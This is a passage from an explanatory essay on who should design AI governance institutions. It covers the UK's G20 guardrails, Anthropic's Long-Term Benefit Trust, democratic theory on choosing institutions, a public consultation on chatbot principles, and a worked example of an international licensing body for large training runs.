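Almost any government could accept this list because it leaves the hard choices open. The "we" in the first guardrail could be a model's users, its developer or the government of the country where it runs, who may want different things. The third guardrail doesn't specify who appoints the experts or what happens if they find a problem. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, so British officials will write an early draft, which will give them influence over the standards.

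*UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Burnham has said governments must take the biggest decisions about AI rather than leave them to technology companies. Two days before announcing the guardrails, he spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and asked them, among other things, what governments should be doing. It was sensible to ask them because they know what their unreleased models can do, but they also have more to gain or lose from the answer than almost anyone else.

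Leaving design to the powerful is difficult because they can also refuse to cooperate. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) describes a plan that has to overcome American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies. India's prime minister called for a global compact on AI at the 2025 G20 summit. Deccan Herald noted that this went against the American position, because Washington had already rejected centralised international control.

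Britain has also decided to seek international agreement before passing an AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids writing rules that a treaty might soon replace, but if the talks fail, Britain will have neither a treaty nor a dedicated law.

Companies sometimes design institutions meant to restrain them. In 2023 Anthropic described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees would elect a growing share of its board, and eventually a majority, giving people who wouldn't profit from a risky decision power over it.

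Anthropic chose the first trustees, and those trustees choose their successors. As a safeguard in case the arrangement failed, the design also let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Investors were unlikely to accept a body that nobody could correct. But this means that shareholders, who would bear the financial cost of caution, can overrule the trustees, while people outside the company whom its models might harm cannot.

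### Democracy as a way to choose other institutions

The last group with a claim is everyone who has to live with the results. Knight and Johnson defend a form of this claim in *The Priority of Democracy* (2011). *The Political Consequences of Learning* (2013) explains that they accept that a market, a court or a bureaucracy may do a particular job as well as voting or better. They give democracy priority in deciding which institution should do which job and whether it is still doing it well.

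They argue that people who want different things have to choose institutions together, and that debating and then voting makes them state their reasons and shows how many others share them. It also lets them try an arrangement and change it if it doesn't work. The US Congress can delegate monetary policy to the Federal Reserve without betraying democracy because it can later reverse that decision. Similarly, a legislature could let experts set a safety limit for AI, provided it kept the power to replace them.

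This works only if people have a roughly equal chance to influence the outcome, which is seldom true of AI policy. In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy* (2013), the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule adds that citizens might decide to suspend ordinary democracy because of a short-term danger, and that it isn't clear what Knight and Johnson could say to them. A frightening AI incident could easily lead to such a decision. A constitution can protect some rights from majority vote, but then someone other than the current majority is choosing the institutions.

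A more basic problem is deciding who gets a vote. According to the "all-affected principle", everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. This seems right for AI, since a virus engineered with a model's help could harm people outside the country that licensed the model. But the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected depends on what people decide and which options they consider. The voters would therefore have to be chosen before the decision that determines who should vote. Goodin concluded that the principle, taken seriously, would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

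Equal votes may also be wrong when stakes are very unequal. Suppose 600 people would each gain 1 unit from a rule and 400 would each lose 5. The rule passes by 600 votes to 400, although the losses total 2,000 and the gains only 600. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey proposed in 2010 that people's power should be proportional to their stakes, in which case this rule would fail. But somebody would first have to measure the stakes, and the losers would have good reason to exaggerate theirs.

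The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argued in 2022 that people judge AI governance too much by its results and too little by its procedures. They hold that a legitimate global system must be at least minimally democratic, and that much existing AI governance is not. By this standard, a committee of engineers could write an excellent rule and still have no right to impose it.

In 2023 the political scientist Jonas Tallberg and colleagues set out a research programme on how global AI governance comes about and what would make it just and democratic. In 2024 Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith examined what companies, campaign groups and others had told the EU about regulating AI. All types of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses favoured looser rules than the rest did, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. Including more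 of the people affected would therefore probably change the rules as well as make them look fairer.

### What a thousand Americans changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. They chose the sample to be broadly representative of adults by age, gender, income and region. Participants used Polis, an online platform where they could propose a principle or vote on other people's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

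The software found two groups whose members tended to vote alike, and the organisers selected statements that did well in both. Suppose one group has 700 members and the other 300. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller, while another has the support of 60% of each. A simple count favours the first by 72% to 60%. Polis multiplies the two groups' rates of agreement, which favours the second by 0.36 to 0.27. This protects the smaller group, but the organisers chose the method, and they also removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or impossible to carry out.

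About half of the ideas in the public's list matched principles Anthropic already used. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible. The researchers then trained one small model on each list. The two models were about equally capable, but the one trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability.

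The lasting change to Anthropic's product was modest. In 2024 the company added a principle on respect for disability rights to those it used for its Claude 3 models, and credited the exercise. Many consultations achieve less, but participants didn't choose the questions and couldn't require the company to adopt anything. The method also excluded statements on which the two groups disagreed most sharply, such as those about putting marginalised communities first, or individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. An institution that regulates AI can't always leave out such divisive questions.

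### Who would write a licensing body's statute?

Suppose 30 governments want an international body to license the largest training runs, the computing work that produces the most powerful models. A company planning a run above a certain size would have to submit a safety plan and wait for permission. The four answers would lead to rather different bodies.

| Who designs it | Who drafts the statute | Who could block it | Who could amend it later |
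|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by consent | A conference of all the governments | Any one of them | All of them together |
| Experts | Engineers and security specialists | The governments that must adopt the draft | The experts, for technical limits |
| Those able to act | States that host the largest runs, with their companies | Any state the others can't do without | The same states |
| Those affected | Elected or randomly chosen representatives | A majority of voters or their legislatures | The same people, at regular reviews |

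Whoever drafts the statute must decide how large an AI training run has to be to need a licence and how much an application should cost. If applying costs $20 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a $2 billion run and 10% to that of a $200 million run. Large companies might welcome a rule that weighs more on smaller rivals, so a potential competitor needs to check any draft written with their help. The states that wrote the first draft of the International Atomic Energy Agency's statute had a similar conflict of interest, because they expected reserved seats on its board.

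A country's power to block the body won't depend only on the statute. Suppose American companies carry out 70 of the 100 largest AI training runs, Chinese companies 20 and everyone else 10. A body without either country would license 10 runs. If the United States joined, it would license 80, but American companies might object to rules that their Chinese rivals could ignore. The United States would therefore have something close to a veto, even if the statute gives each of the 30 governments one vote and no formal veto.

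The rules for amending the statute may matter most, because the drafters can't know what training runs will look like in ten years. Suppose a change to the statute needs 20 of the 30 votes. Eleven governments that like the original terms can then keep an outdated size limit in place indefinitely. If the statute instead expires after five years unless 20 governments renew it, 11 that never wanted a licence can abolish the body. A compromise would keep the body but make the size limit expire, so that the members have to agree on a new one.

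Theories of institutions differ on which of these powers people should worry about. If licensing is mainly a coordination problem, any competent group can write the draft, and the 30 governments should sign the first workable one. That approach would probably suit the application form. If licensing is mainly a technical problem with an agreed goal, experts should draft the statute after legislatures tell them how to weigh the two kinds of error.

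On the conflict view, a government should work out what it would do without an agreement before it studies the proposed text. Countries with few AI companies may still have bargaining power because they have large markets or, like the Netherlands, make equipment needed to produce advanced chips. They would do better to ask for amendment rights before they join, while they can still withhold their agreement.

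If institutions decide which interests count, the most important clause may be the one listing the grounds for refusing to let a company train an AI system. If a statute lists only catastrophic risk, a translator who expects to lose her job has no grounds to object. The default rule also affects who is hurt by delay. Delay hurts objectors if the company may start training unless the institution refuses within 90 days, but it hurts the company if training must wait for approval.

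These powers don't all have to go to the same people. Legislatures could choose the aims, experts could draft the tests, and the states that host the largest runs would still have to agree to enforce the result. This gives each group the job it is best placed to do, but it also gives each a chance to stop the whole plan, a drawback Buchanan and Tullock warned about. In the experiment with fines, people who supported the fine cooperated more when their own group's votes had brought it in, which is some reason to accept part of that risk.

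### If the body were neutral after all

If everyone agreed on which training runs were too dangerous, and the licence cost every company and country the same share of its gains, they would have nothing left to fight over. The case for leaving the design to experts would then be much stronger. By Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, even a single official might be enough.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing Knight and Johnson's book, points out that even people who agreed on what they wanted could hardly ever know in advance which institution would achieve it. To find out that the licensing body was failing, they would need to ask people other than the official who ran it. This argument for wide participation doesn't depend on a conflict of interest. It supports a right to complain and regular outside review more clearly than a vote for everyone.

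They would also have to argue about authority. If Erman and Furendal are right, people are entitled to some say in the rules they live under even when the rules are good. Others would answer that nobody needs a vote on which port number a program uses, or on a licence that treats everyone alike. Much would depend on how long the agreement about aims was likely to last, since new technology could end it, as it did with radio frequencies.
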